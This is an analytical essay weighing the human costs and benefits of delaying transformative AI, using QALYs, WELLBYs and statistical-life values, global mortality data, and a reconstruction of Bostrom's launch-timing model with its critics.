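| A 60-year-old dies | 20 | 16 | 100 | $14.2 million |
| A 20-year-old dies | 60 | 48 | 300 | $14.2 million |
| A 60-year-old is ill for a year | 0 | 0.3 | 2 | $0 |

The younger person's death is three times as bad as the older person's in life-years, QALYs and WELLBYs, but equally bad in dollars, because American agencies generally assign the same value to a life at any age. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted a doubled value for children in 2024 but withdrew it in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*.

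Official money values also differ. At British rates, the older woman's 16 QALYs are worth £1.12 million and her 100 WELLBYs are worth £1.3 million. The American figure is roughly eight to ten times as high, and higher American incomes cannot explain most of the gap. The British evidence is also limited. A UK government review found only three original UK studies of the value of a life-year and three of the value of a QALY.

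The choice of unit can change whether a delay is worthwhile. In the imaginary world of 8 billion people with 60 million deaths a year, suppose that a cure would give those who die another 20 years each, and that the average living person has 40 years left. If every death counts equally, the deaths during a one-year delay equal 0.75% of those in a catastrophe, so the delay must reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.75 percentage points to break even, before accounting for background risk and side effects. If life-years are counted instead, the required reduction is half as large, 0.375 points, because the people who die during the delay lose fewer years than the average person would in a catastrophe.

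### The neutral point

The 100 WELLBYs in the table depend on the assumption that a life satisfaction of 2 is as bad as being dead. This level is called the neutral point. If a person would live another L years at a life satisfaction of W, and the neutral point is N, the value of those years in WELLBYs is

L × (W − N)

*Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) shows how much the value of extra years of life depends on the neutral point, N. Thirty more years at a life satisfaction (W) of 7 are worth 150 WELLBYs if N is 2, but only 60 if N is 5. If W is below N, living longer counts as a loss.

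Dupret and Plant collected eight survey estimates, which range from 0.56 to 6.05 and average 2.82. Much of the variation comes from the wording. In one British pilot survey, people put the point where life is no longer worth living at 1.26 on average, but the point between satisfied and dissatisfied at 5.30. In the largest survey, 1,800 people in Brazil, China and the UK compared policies. Their answers gave an estimate of 2.39 when the policies prevented deaths and 2.54 when they led to more people existing.

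One possible neutral point is 5, the middle of the scale, where someone is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied. The calculation would then treat the death of anyone below 5 as a gain. That was more than 40% of people in 2020, by the figures in a forum post, *Global life satisfaction distribution*, which estimates that the world average was only 5.14. With a neutral point of 0, no life could be bad, even one of constant agony. The Treasury's discussion paper prefers 1 to 2, partly because far more people report a satisfaction of 2 or less than take their own lives. This is weak evidence, since people may stay alive out of fear, hope or concern for their families.

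Dupret and Plant suggest that the location of the neutral point may depend on the theory of well-being. A hedonist could reasonably put it at the middle of a happiness scale. Someone who thinks well-being consists in people's own judgments of their lives could let each person decide where it lies.

A higher neutral point makes delay harder to justify. If death were the only loss, the neutral point would not matter, because it changes the value of the lives lost by waiting and the lives lost in a catastrophe by the same proportion. But waiting also postpones improvements for people who survive, and the size of these improvements does not depend on the neutral point. Suppose that in the imaginary world everyone's life satisfaction is 6 before the transition and 7 after it. The delay then loses 8 billion WELLBYs in postponed improvements, on top of the deaths. The break-even risk reduction is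 about 0.9 percentage points with a neutral point of 2 and about 1.6 with a neutral point of 5, because the higher neutral point lowers the value of survival but not the value of the postponed improvements.

### Money and the price of a life

Money values raise another problem, because what people will pay for safety depends on what they can afford. The US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life rose from $9.1 million in 2012 to $14.2 million in 2025 because prices and real incomes increased. Differences between countries are much larger. *Income elasticities and global values of a statistical life* gives averages of $107,000 for the poorest group of countries and $6.4 million for the richest. If a worldwide calculation used these figures, one death in the richest group would count as much as about 60 in the poorest, although people in rich countries do not lose 60 times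 as much well-being by dying.

One solution is to use the same value of a statistical life for everyone. OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* includes a global figure as well as separate ones for richer and poorer countries. Another solution is to give more weight to money that goes to poorer people, because an extra pound does more for them. The Treasury's formula for groups within the UK divides the national median income by the group's median income and raises the result to the power of 1.3. Between countries, the same formula would give a country with a tenth of the reference income a weight of about 20. The value of a statistical life there might be about a tenth as high, since outside the United States it rises roughly in line with income. After weighting, a death there would count about twice as much as one in a country with the reference income.

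A further objection concerns Jones's work on how much to spend on AI safety. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones values a life at $10 million, so society should be willing to pay $100,000 per person to avoid a 1% risk of death. But some charities can save a life for about $5,000, so the money spent to avoid a 1% risk to one American could instead save about 20 lives. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates such costs by comparing spending with results. Its figure for its top charities was $3,500 to $5,500 in 2025, according to the forum post *Can Bill Gates Save A Life for Under $2,000?*.

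The $10 million is an estimate of what preventing a death is worth to the people at risk, while the $5,000 is the cost of preventing one in the places where it is cheapest. Being able to save a life cheaply, for example with a mosquito net, does not make that life less valuable. The objection does show that a large benefit is not enough to justify spending, since the same money might do more good elsewhere.

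This argument has less force against a delay, because governments could not simply give charities the income that a delay would cost, and charities could not save lives at $5,000 each on that scale. If a delay cost $1 trillion, it would be equivalent to 200 million lives at that price, more than three times the number of people who die in a year. At $10 million per life, the same sum is equivalent to 100,000 lives. Anyone who converts lost income into lives should say which price they used, because the results differ by a factor of 2,000.

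### What the units miss

None of these units was designed for lives that last for centuries. The value of a statistical life comes from the choices of people who expect to live for decades, so the $14.2 million figure does not measure how much they would pay to protect 1,000 years of life. QALYs and WELLBYs can cover any length of time, but only by assuming that the value of a year does not depend on when it comes in a life or how long that life is. Some philosophers think that a life that improves is better than one that declines, even if the totals are equal. Others doubt that the tenth century of a life would be worth as much as the first.

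The scales also have upper limits, 1 for a QALY score and 10 for life satisfaction. With a neutral point of 2 and a world average of 5.14 for life satisfaction, a year of the best possible life is worth only about two and a half times an average year today. If AI made lives far better than any so far, a survey could not record the difference. People might also judge their lives by new standards and continue to answer 7.

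Surveys can measure some of the value of work. The Treasury's wellbeing guidance puts the benefit of having a job at 0.46 points of life satisfaction a year, in addition to the income. A delay that let someone keep a job for another year would therefore count as almost half a WELLBY. But the estimate comes from a society where most adults are expected to work and unemployment may feel like failure. In a world where nobody needed a job, people might miss work much less. Bostrom has argued that life could still be meaningful in such a world, while Haggstrom suspects that most readers find Bostrom's scenarios repellent.

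Autonomy is harder to detect, because people might hand over so many decisions to AI that they no longer controlled their own societies, and still report high satisfaction. The value of living in a familiar world is hard to measure for a similar reason. An old man may value his trade, his language and the customs of his town, but a survey taken after these have disappeared would reach only people who had adapted to the change.

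The Green Book offers a partial remedy for benefits that nobody can price. Officials calculate how large the missing benefit would have to be to change the decision, then judge whether that size is plausible. For example, a year of delay that otherwise caused a net loss of 4 billion WELLBYs would still be worthwhile if another year of autonomy and a familiar world were worth more than half a point of life satisfaction to the average person.

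### Leaving out animals and AI

A measure of human well-being also omits animals and any AI systems that may be sentient (able to have good or bad experiences). The practical reason is that the tools depend on human answers. A hen can't report how satisfied she is with her life, and any weighting of her suffering against a person's would be largely a guess. Some people also think that humans have stronger claims on one another than animals have on them. Official measures are often narrower still. The Green Book, for example, counts only benefits to residents of the United Kingdom.

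The main argument against counting only human well-being is that theories of well-being give little support for doing so. If pain is bad because of how it feels, it is bad in a pig too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most common view is that a single account of well-being applies to every individual whose life can go well or badly, including animals and perhaps AI. Others think humans and animals need different accounts, but that would not make animals' well-being worthless.

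Including animals could change the result in either direction. People kill tens of billions of farmed land animals each year. If advanced AI made meat substitutes cheap enough to end factory farming, a year's delay would prolong suffering on a huge scale. If it made factory farming cheaper, the delay would postpone an increase in suffering. A delay would also postpone the lives of any sentient AI systems, both good and bad, but it might give researchers time to find out which systems can suffer before companies make very large numbers of them.

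## What people lose and gain in a year of waiting

About 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. A one-year delay would cause fewer extra deaths than that, because transformative AI could not save all of these people and medicine would keep improving during the delay. The benefits of waiting would include another year of life for everyone whom a catastrophe would have killed.

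### Deaths, illness and poverty today

Official estimates of annual deaths worldwide differ slightly. The United Nations estimates 62.4 million for 2024, as reported in Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2024). The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates 61 million for 2023 in *Global health gains face threat of reversal* (2026), and warns that only about a third of those deaths had information about their cause. Figures for particular diseases therefore depend heavily on statistical models.

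Noncommunicable diseases, such as heart disease, cancer and diabetes, caused 74% of deaths in 2023, up from 58% in 2000, according to Global Issues' *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026). Ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the heart, killed about 9.5 million people. Dementia rose from 19th to 5th among the leading causes of death.

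Most people who die each year are adults. In *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries*, Schumacher, Zheng and colleagues (2025) count 60.1 million deaths in 2023, including 4.67 million of children under five. These children account for 8% of deaths but roughly a fifth of the life-years lost, since each could have lived another 80 years or more.

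*Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (Hay, Ong and colleagues, 2025) estimates that early death took 1.81 billion years of life in 2023, or about 30 per death. This type of estimate counts how many more years each person could have expected to live in very good conditions, given their age at death. It therefore gives a rough idea of what excellent medicine could achieve without slowing ageing. Heart disease takes fewer years per death, about 22 by the WHO figures, because the people it kills tend to be older.

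Hay and colleagues estimate that illness took another 990 million years of healthy life in 2023. According to the World Bank's *Poverty*, 811 million people live on less than $3 a day in 2026, and progress in reducing poverty has slowed sharply over the past decade.

### How much later would better medicine arrive?

Amodei has predicted that powerful AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years (quoted in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI*, 2024). According to McCarty's summary in *Levers for Biological Progress*, the advances Amodei imagines include preventing or treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers. Angelo (2026) reports that some people in medicine think such forecasts go too far.

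If Amodei is right, medicine will advance between 5 and 20 times as fast as it would without AI. Suppose the figure is 10. In the first year after the transition, researchers would make ten ordinary years of progress. If the transition came a year later, they would make only one ordinary year of progress in that time, and would end up nine behind. At the faster pace, nine ordinary years take 0.9 of a calendar year, so each later advance would arrive 0.9 years late. In general, if a is the pace of medicine during the wait and A is the pace after the transition, a one-year delay postpones medical advances by

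1 − a/A years

If existing AI had already doubled the pace of medicine, a one-year delay would postpone medical advances by 0.8 years. If existing AI had raised the pace by half and transformative AI would only double the original pace, the delay would postpone them by 0.25 years. People who doubt that AI can transform medicine should therefore expect relatively little to be lost from a delay.

Clinical trials are the main reason to doubt that AI would bring new treatments quickly. They now take nearly 7.5 years on average, according to OpenAI. In an interview, Amodei speculated that trials might take about one year once AI can design better drugs. Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that a lack of intelligence is rarely the main obstacle. Hospitals have to recruit patients, and companies have to work out what regulators want. Many chronic diseases also develop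 over decades, so researchers must wait a long time to see whether a treatment prevents disability or death. AI also needs detailed data from early human studies before it can design good drugs.

One response, in a discussion at Asimov Press, is that a drug with dramatic effects would not need the usual long series of studies. This is partly right, because in a simple comparison of two groups, the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect. A drug that works five times as well needs only a twenty-fifth as many patients. But a trial cannot show that even a perfect drug prevents dementia until people in the untreated group start to develop it.

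Much of the work of developing a drug remains after its discovery. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. The company announced that the first patient in the drug's Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval, received it on 9 September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

A year's delay can do just as much harm when drug trials are long. If AI had found rentosertib a year earlier, its trial could have started earlier and patients could have had the drug a year sooner. The same is true when treatments spread slowly. Suppose that after the transition AI medicine prevents 10% of deaths in the first year, 20% in the second, and so on up to 60%. If everything happens a year later, an extra 10% of a normal year's deaths occur in each of six years. The total is 60% of one year's deaths, the same as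 if the delayed treatments had been due to reach everyone at once. The deaths are spread over a longer period, though, which matters if later benefits are discounted. At the British rate of 1.5% for health, a death 20 years from now counts for about a quarter less than a death today.

Delaying AI by a year does less harm when something unrelated to AI determines when people benefit. Suppose a district in a poor country will have no working clinic until 2045. A vaccine finished in 2038 with prompt AI, or in 2039 after a delay, would reach children there in 2045 either way. If hospitals already have more promising drugs than they can test, a pause in discovery may only shorten the queue. But if economic growth from AI would have paid for the clinic sooner, or AI would have helped hospitals run more trials, the delay would postpone the clinic and the trials too.

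Delivering health care is already a serious problem. WHO's index of access to essential health services rose only from 68 to 71 between 2015 and 2023, and a quarter of the world's people face financial hardship because of health costs. Donors also cut grants for basic health by $1.5 billion between 2023 and 2024, according to the United Nations' *No poverty*. CIDRAP's *Fragile progress on global public health under threat* reports that aid cuts by the United States and other rich countries have disrupted medical services.

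Many children who die of infections could have survived with existing treatments. AI might save such children by making their countries richer or improving their health services, but a new drug alone might not. Preventing deaths from heart disease and dementia is more likely to require new science, but the people saved would gain fewer years than the children unless medicine also slowed ageing.

If AI would eventually end extreme poverty, a delay could leave hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty for another year. But the World Bank says that economic growth alone is not enough to end it, and the poor increasingly live in places with conflict or weak institutions, where new wealth might be slow to reach them.

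### What waiting gives

If transformative AI is going to kill everyone, a one-year delay gives everyone another year to live. With 8.2 billion people and a 10% chance of extinction, the expected gain is 820 million life-years. People would gain this time even if safety research made no progress during the year. Some children would also be born who otherwise would not have existed. Ritchie and Mathieu give a figure of 132 million births in 2025. Whether the months such children would live count as a benefit is a moral question.

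Workers might also keep their jobs longer. This matters most where losing a job means losing all income. The United Nations reports that only 16.7% of unemployed people have any unemployment protection. If AI would put 500 million people out of work, another year in their jobs would be worth about 230 million WELLBYs at the British Treasury's rate, in addition to their wages.

Postponing a harm does not prevent it. If AI would cause ten years of unemployment and then lasting prosperity, a delay would give a young worker one more year in the old economy and one less year of prosperity, with the same ten bad years in between. An older worker might retire before the unemployment began and avoid it. A delay could also help younger workers if governments used the time to prepare, but they would have to move much faster than usual. The share of unemployed people with protection rose by only 1.3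 percentage points in nearly a decade.

### The value of a one-day delay

A rough estimate from an online forum puts the value of delaying AGI by one day at about $500 million. Its author assumes a 10% chance that AGI causes an existential catastrophe, assumes the catastrophe would kill everyone, and rounds the population up to 10 billion. A one-day delay would give each person who would have died one more day, for an expected total of 1 billion days of life.

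The author converts this into money using the cost of saving lives through charity. If another $300 million in donations would save 30,000 lives, each life costs $10,000 to save, or roughly 50 cents per day of life. At that price, a billion days cost $500 million, which is the amount effective charities would need to do as much good as the delay. This does not mean that anyone could buy a day of delay for that sum.

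The estimate omits the people who die during the extra day and whom AI might have saved. With the actual population of 8.2 billion and a 10% risk, a day's delay gains about 2.2 million expected life-years. About 170,000 people die each day. If the transition has a 90% chance of going well and would then have saved all of them, the delay leads to an expected 153,000 deaths. The gain and the loss are equal if each of these people would have lived about 15 more years. If they would have lived longer, the delay does more harm than good unless it also makes AI safer.

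The author also omits the large benefit of greater safety. If a year of waiting reduces a 10% risk by half a percentage point, and people have an average of 40 years left, the lower risk saves about 4.5 million life-years per day of delay. That is twice the only benefit the author counts.

Postponing extinction has value even if the eventual loss is just as large, because people live more years in total. Suppose there are always 10 billion people with an average of 50 years left. Extinction then destroys 500 billion life-years whether it happens today or in a century, but if it happens in a century, the population lives another trillion life-years first.

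### Funding longevity research instead

Some opponents of fast AI development argue that people who want longer lives should pay for research on ageing directly. They point out that AI companies spend about $200 billion a year on research, while the world spends less than $10 billion on longevity. They argue that if the larger sum went to longevity, people might get the same medical benefits with almost no risk of extinction.

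The usual reply is that people are not very good at turning money into medical progress. According to OpenAI, the cost of developing a drug has roughly doubled every nine years, a rate that would multiply it by ten in 30 years. Even with more money, new drugs would have to go through the same slow trials. A pause in AI would also not by itself redirect the $200 billion, since investors put that money into AI expecting a profit.

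How well extra funding could make up for a delay depends on how much transformative AI would speed up medicine. If AI would make medicine ten times as fast, a one-year delay would postpone medical advances by 0.9 years, and doubling today's pace through better funding would reduce that to 0.8 years. If AI would only triple the pace, the same doubling would reduce the postponement from about 0.67 to 0.33 years. Direct funding is therefore a much better substitute for AI if the sceptics are right about medicine than if Amodei is.

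A major success against ageing would lower the risk of dying while waiting for safer AI. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years, without AGI. Waiting 50 years would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. He thinks such a breakthrough is more likely if AGI is still several decades away. Spending on trial capacity and clinics looks like a safer investment, because patients would benefit whether transformative AI came early or late.

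### Low, middle and high estimates

The net cost of a one-year delay in life-years, before counting any change in transition risk or background risk, is

(1 − p) × deaths per year × share AI could prevent × postponement × extra years per person − p × population

where p is the probability that the transition kills everyone. The first part is the loss from later medicine, and the second is the extra year of life before a catastrophe.

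| Assumption or result | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per year | 62 million | 62 million | 62 million |
| Population | 8.2 billion | 8.2 billion | 8.2 billion |
| Probability of extinction | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Pace of medicine while waiting | 1.5 times ordinary | 2 times | 1 times |
| Pace after transformative AI | 2 times ordinary | 10 times | 20 times |
| Postponement of medical advances | 0.25 years | 0.8 years | 0.95 years |
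| Share of deaths AI could eventually prevent | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| Extra years per person saved | 10 | 30 | 1,400 |
| Life-years lost to later medicine | 0.06 billion | 0.94 billion | 66.8 billion |
| Life-years gained before a catastrophe | 0.82 billion | 0.82 billion | 0.82 billion |
| Net cost of the delay | −0.76 billion (a gain) | 0.12 billion | 66 billion |

The shares of deaths that AI could prevent are judgments. The middle share is close to the share of deaths from noncommunicable diseases, and the 30 extra years match the average loss per death in Hay and colleagues' figures. The high estimate uses Bostrom's assumption that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of roughly 1,400 more years of life. If people gained 100 years instead, the high estimate would fall to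 about 4 billion life-years.

In the middle case, the loss and the gain almost cancel, so the result depends heavily on the probability of extinction. The delay loses a net 0.6 billion or so life-years if that probability is 5%, but gains about 0.8 billion if it is 20%. Including illness, as QALYs do, also changes the balance. If AI could prevent 70% of the annual loss of 990 million healthy years to illness, the same 0.8-year postponement would add about 0.5 billion healthy years to the middle estimate of the loss.

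## Counting only people who already exist

On a person-affecting view, an outcome matters only through its effects on particular people. Bostrom and others apply a version of this view to AI that includes only people who are alive at the time of the decision. If a woman dies next year of a disease that AI could have cured, that is a loss, as her death in an AI catastrophe would be. But if a catastrophe prevents anyone from being born in 2150, that is not a further loss on this view, because there is nobody for whom it is bad.

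Many people already think this way about having children. A couple who decide against a third child do not seem to have harmed the child they might have had, but they would harm their two existing children by withholding medicine from them. Giving equal weight to every possible future person makes the 8 billion people alive today a tiny share of the total. Some people reject any theory with that result, and this view avoids it.

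The view gives a stranger's life the same weight as one's own, although critics sometimes call it selfish. A healthy 25-year-old who accepts the view may have to support an earlier launch than would be best for her, because older people cannot wait as long.

In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, one defender argued that most people care far more about their living relatives than about distant descendants. He cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked in the simplest way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. This is weak evidence that only existing people count, because it shows at most that many people share that view. People may also do little for the distant future only because they doubt they can affect it.

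### A plain count of deaths

The simplest person-affecting calculation counts deaths. If AI would have saved everyone who dies during a one-year delay, the delay causes 62 million deaths. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, each percentage point of transition risk adds 82 million expected deaths. The delay therefore prevents more expected deaths than it causes if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

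Like the short equation at the start, this count overstates the harm of delay because it omits the chance that the transition would have failed anyway and the extra year of life for everyone who survives the wait. If extinction were certain, the count would attribute about 600 million deaths to a ten-year delay, although most people would live ten years longer because of it.

### Bostrom's life-expectancy model

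Bostrom's paper, which appeared in February 2026, avoids these errors by calculating how many more years the average living person can expect. People face a constant yearly death rate, m₀, until someone launches superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, the rate drops to a much lower constant, m₁. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a launch t years from now and a transition risk of p(t) at that time, the expected number of remaining years is

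V(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t)) / m₁

The first part is the number of years a person can expect to live before the launch. In the second part, e^(−m₀t) is the chance of surviving until the launch, 1 − p(t) is the chance that the launch succeeds, and 1/m₁ is the number of years a person can expect to live after a successful launch.

Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 because life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, which he rounds to an average of 40 remaining years. He sets m₁ at 1/1,400, the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, as in the high estimate of lost life-years above. He considers this cautious because AI might also prevent accidents, infections and suicides.

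Suppose the risk is 20%. An immediate launch gives the average person 0.8 × 1,400, or 1,120 years. Launching a year later at the same risk gives about 1,093 years. The average person loses about 27 years by waiting because 2.5% of people die before they can benefit. Each percentage point of risk removed adds back nearly 14 years, so the delay breaks even if the risk falls by about two points.

A general rule follows from the rate at which V changes as the launch moves later:

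dV/dt = e^(−m₀t) × [1 − m₀(1 − p)/m₁ − (dp/dt)/m₁]

Inside the brackets, the 1 is the time people live while they wait. The next term is the loss from deaths during the wait. The last term is a gain when safety work is succeeding, because dp/dt is then negative. Waiting raises life expectancy when the whole bracket is positive, which means that

yearly fall in risk > m₀(1 − p) − m₁

If the risk is 20%, the right-hand side is 0.025 × 0.8 − 0.0007, or about 1.9 percentage points. Comparing V(1) directly with V(0) gives 1.95 points, so the rule is accurate enough for a one-year delay.

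### Using the actual death rate

A constant death rate of 1/40 per year greatly overstates the harm of a one-year delay. It implies that 2.5% of people, or about 205 million, will die in the next twelve months, while the actual number is about 62 million, or 0.75%. The constant rate gives the right average lifespan but places too many deaths in the first few years. Most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will probably die decades from now.

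For a one-year delay, only the death rate in that year matters. Replacing 0.025 with 0.0075 lowers the break-even risk reduction at a 20% risk from 1.9 percentage points to about 0.5 (0.0075 × 0.8 − 0.0007).

Counting deaths alone gave a threshold of 0.75 points. The new figure is lower partly because a fifth of the people who die while waiting would have died in a failed transition anyway, which reduces the threshold to 0.6 points. The extra year of life for everyone lowers it by another 0.07 points. The ages of those who die don't matter, because Bostrom assumes rejuvenation would give an 80-year-old the same 1,400 years as a 20-year-old.

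The table applies the rule to different levels of risk. Its last column gives the rate of safety progress at which a one-year delay breaks even.

| Initial transition risk | Break-even at a 2.5% death rate | Break-even at a 0.75% death rate | Safety progress needed at a 0.75% death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| 5% | 2.3 points | 0.64 points | 13% |
| 10% | 2.2 points | 0.60 points | 6% |
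| 20% | 1.9 points | 0.53 points | 2.6% |
| 50% | 1.2 points | 0.30 points | 0.6% |

In the first row, a one-year delay would not be worthwhile even if it removed all of the transition risk. It would need to cut the risk by almost 0.7 percentage points, but the risk is only half a point. A one-year delay cannot be worthwhile if the transition risk is below about 0.7% at the actual death rate, or below 2.4% at Bostrom's rate.

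The higher the risk, the smaller the reduction needed to justify a year's delay, because the delay postpones a benefit that people are less likely to receive. A year of ordinary safety work might remove about 5% of the risk, the middle value in the earlier range. At that rate, a one-year delay is worthwhile if the transition risk is above roughly 12%, or above 32% with Bostrom's death rate. If a well-run delay removed 20% of the risk, these thresholds would fall to about 3% and 11%. The choice of death rate therefore determines whether delay is worthwhile for anyone whose estimate of the risk lies between the two thresholds.

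A 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes would raise the threshold from 0.53 to 0.61 points at a 20% transition risk. Bostrom adds that a large nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would be terrible on this view even if humanity eventually recovered, because the victims would be people who exist now.

The threshold would change little if successful AI allowed lives much longer than 1,400 years, a figure some readers object to as arbitrary and possibly too low. If people could expect to live a million years, the threshold at 20% would rise only to 0.6 points. A shorter life would matter more. If success gave people 200 years, the threshold would fall to 0.1 points, because the year spent waiting would add proportionally more to a shorter life.

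### The best time to launch

The same model can also show how long to wait in total. Suppose the risk falls by a fraction g each year, and let r = −ln(1 − g). It is best to wait until the risk has dropped to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

and then launch. If the risk is already below this level, the best time is now. With safety progress of 10% a year, p* is 18.6%. Starting from 20%, the risk reaches that level in eight months. Starting from 50%, it takes 9.4 years.

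Bostrom gives these results for the basic model:

| Rate of safety progress | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| 1% a year | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years |
| 10% a year | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% a year | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% a year | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

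The longest waits occur when the initial risk is high and safety progress is slow but still fast enough to make waiting worthwhile. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves almost nothing, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. Bostrom's published figure of 14.3 years for a 95% risk and progress of 1% a year is a misprint. A reader who rebuilt the model found that the formula gives 31.4 years.

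Launching at the best time can still be very dangerous. If the risk that everyone will die starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the basic model puts the best launch about nine years away, when the risk is still 32%. Waiting longer would make the launch safer, but at the model's high death rate, too many people would die in the meantime.

More realistic death rates make the best wait much longer. If the rate among people alive today starts at 0.75% a year and rises by 0.06 percentage points each year as they age, they have about 41 years left on average, close to Bostrom's 40. With an initial risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best wait is then about seven years, compared with eight months under a constant death rate, and the risk at launch is about 9.5% instead of 18.6%. Bostrom's conclusion that the best delays are short therefore depends heavily on the constant death rate,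 at least when the initial risk is moderate.

Most of his more elaborate models use the same constant death rate. When he lets safety progress speed up once a deployable system exists, the best pause after that point is often between a few months and a few years. The best pause tends to be longer if the death rate also falls to 1/1,400 at that point, and shorter if it doubles to 1/20. If the system is instead five years away, the risk is 20%, and developers can speed up the earlier work, the best launch comes 3.7 years sooner than it otherwise would. A lower death rate in the early years would weaken the reason to hurry but would not remove the advantage of doing safety work on the actual system.

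### Impatience, better lives and diminishing returns

The basic model treats every year of life as equally valuable. Bostrom relaxes this assumption in three steps, and each one changes the result.

He first discounts later years for impatience (pure time preference). At his middle rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 undiscounted years, while the 40 years people can expect without AI are worth about 18. The possible gain shrinks much more than the possible loss, which favors taking more time to make the launch safe. But 3% is high for impatience alone, since the British government's plausible range, described earlier, is 0 to 1%.

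He then supposes that life after a successful launch is better as well as longer. This favours an earlier launch, but the effect is noticeable only when combined with discounting. In the model, people who survive the wait still receive their full 1,400 good years. Postponing those years leaves them no worse off unless they value later years less than earlier ones.

Discounting can have either effect once life after the launch is better. If later life is k times as good as life now and the yearly discount rate is ρ, the one-year rule becomes

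yearly fall in risk > (m₀ + ρ)(1 − p) − (m₁ + ρ)/k

At a 20% risk, a higher discount rate favours an earlier launch if life afterwards is more than 1.25 times as good as life now, because impatient people do not want to wait for the improvement. If life afterwards is less than 1.25 times as good, a higher rate favours delay.

The third step lets additional years count for less as a life gets longer. Many people would value an extra ten years much more if they had 30 left than if they had 1,390. Bostrom makes the value of x discounted, quality-adjusted years proportional to x^(1 − γ), where γ measures how quickly the value of extra years declines. His middle figure for γ is 0.26, from studies of how people trade length of life against other things.

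With this curvature, doubling a lifespan makes it only about 1.67 times as valuable. A person offered a coin toss between immediate death and twice as many remaining years should therefore refuse. The bet would be worth taking only if winning gave them at least about two and a half times as many years.

The next table shows the effect of these changes at an initial risk of 20%. The two columns of waiting times are Bostrom's and assume safety progress of 10% a year. The break-even figures follow from his formulas, using first his death rate and then the actual one.

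| Version of the model | One-year break-even, 2.5% death rate | One-year break-even, 0.75% death rate | Best wait from a 20% risk | Best wait from a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1.9 points | 0.5 points | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discounting | 1.3 points | None needed | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good | 2.9 points | 1.5 points | None | 6.7 years |
| 3% discounting, life ten times as good | 4.1 points | 2.7 points | None | 4.1 years |
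| 3% discounting, life twice as good, γ = 0.26 | 1.5 points | 0.4 points | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

"None needed" means that a one-year delay would be slightly better than an immediate launch even if it did not improve safety. In that case, the discounted benefits of the launch are so small that a guaranteed year of life is worth more than what people lose by waiting.

With the actual death rate, the threshold at a 20% risk ranges from zero to almost three points. People who agree about every fact and count only existing people can still disagree this much because they differ in how impatient they are and how they value very long or very good lives. In the last row, diminishing returns, which favour delay, nearly cancel out better lives, which favour speed, so the result is close to that of the basic model.

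### What the 97% figure means

The most striking number in the paper comes from its simplest model, in which the only choices are to launch superintelligence immediately or never. Never launching gives the average person 40 years. Launching gives 1,400 years with probability 1 − x, where x is the chance that everyone dies. Launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

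A 97% risk is not necessarily acceptable when people can wait. Suppose the risk is 80% and safety work can halve it every year. An immediate launch gives 280 expected years, far better than 40, but a launch after about four and a half years, when the risk is down to roughly 3%, gives about 1,210. The two-option model is relevant to a permanent ban, but it cannot settle whether to delay for a year. In discussing such a ban, Bostrom has in mind writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who propose a treaty of unlimited duration, although he notes that they seem to want superintelligence eventually.

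The limit also depends heavily on the assumptions. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. With a 3% discount rate and 1,400-year lives at today's quality, it would be about 44%. If life were also twice as good and γ were 0.26, it would be about 61%. Unequal access would lower the limit. If one survivor in ten lived for 1,400 years and the rest gained nothing, the average survivor would live 176 years, and the limit without discounting would fall to 77%.

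The 97% limit also does not apply to the chance that AI has the wrong goals, because such an AI might not kill everyone. But in the discussion of the paper, one critic objected that most people might survive in permanent servitude to whoever controlled the AI, which could be worse than death. The model cannot represent this outcome because it assigns zero remaining years of life to every failure.

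### Letting most people die for the benefit of a few

Bostrom notes that the risk in his model could also stand for the share of the population that dies at launch. A critic applied this reading to a hypothetical machine that would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. The average would be 42 years, compared with 40 without the machine, so the simple model favors using it, a result most people would find monstrous.

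The critic then argued that the AI gamble is worse than the machine. The machine leaves about 250 million survivors, who could have children and rebuild, while the gamble has a 97% chance of leaving nobody. Anyone who cares even slightly about what happens after the present generation should therefore prefer the machine, and if the machine is unacceptable, so is the gamble.

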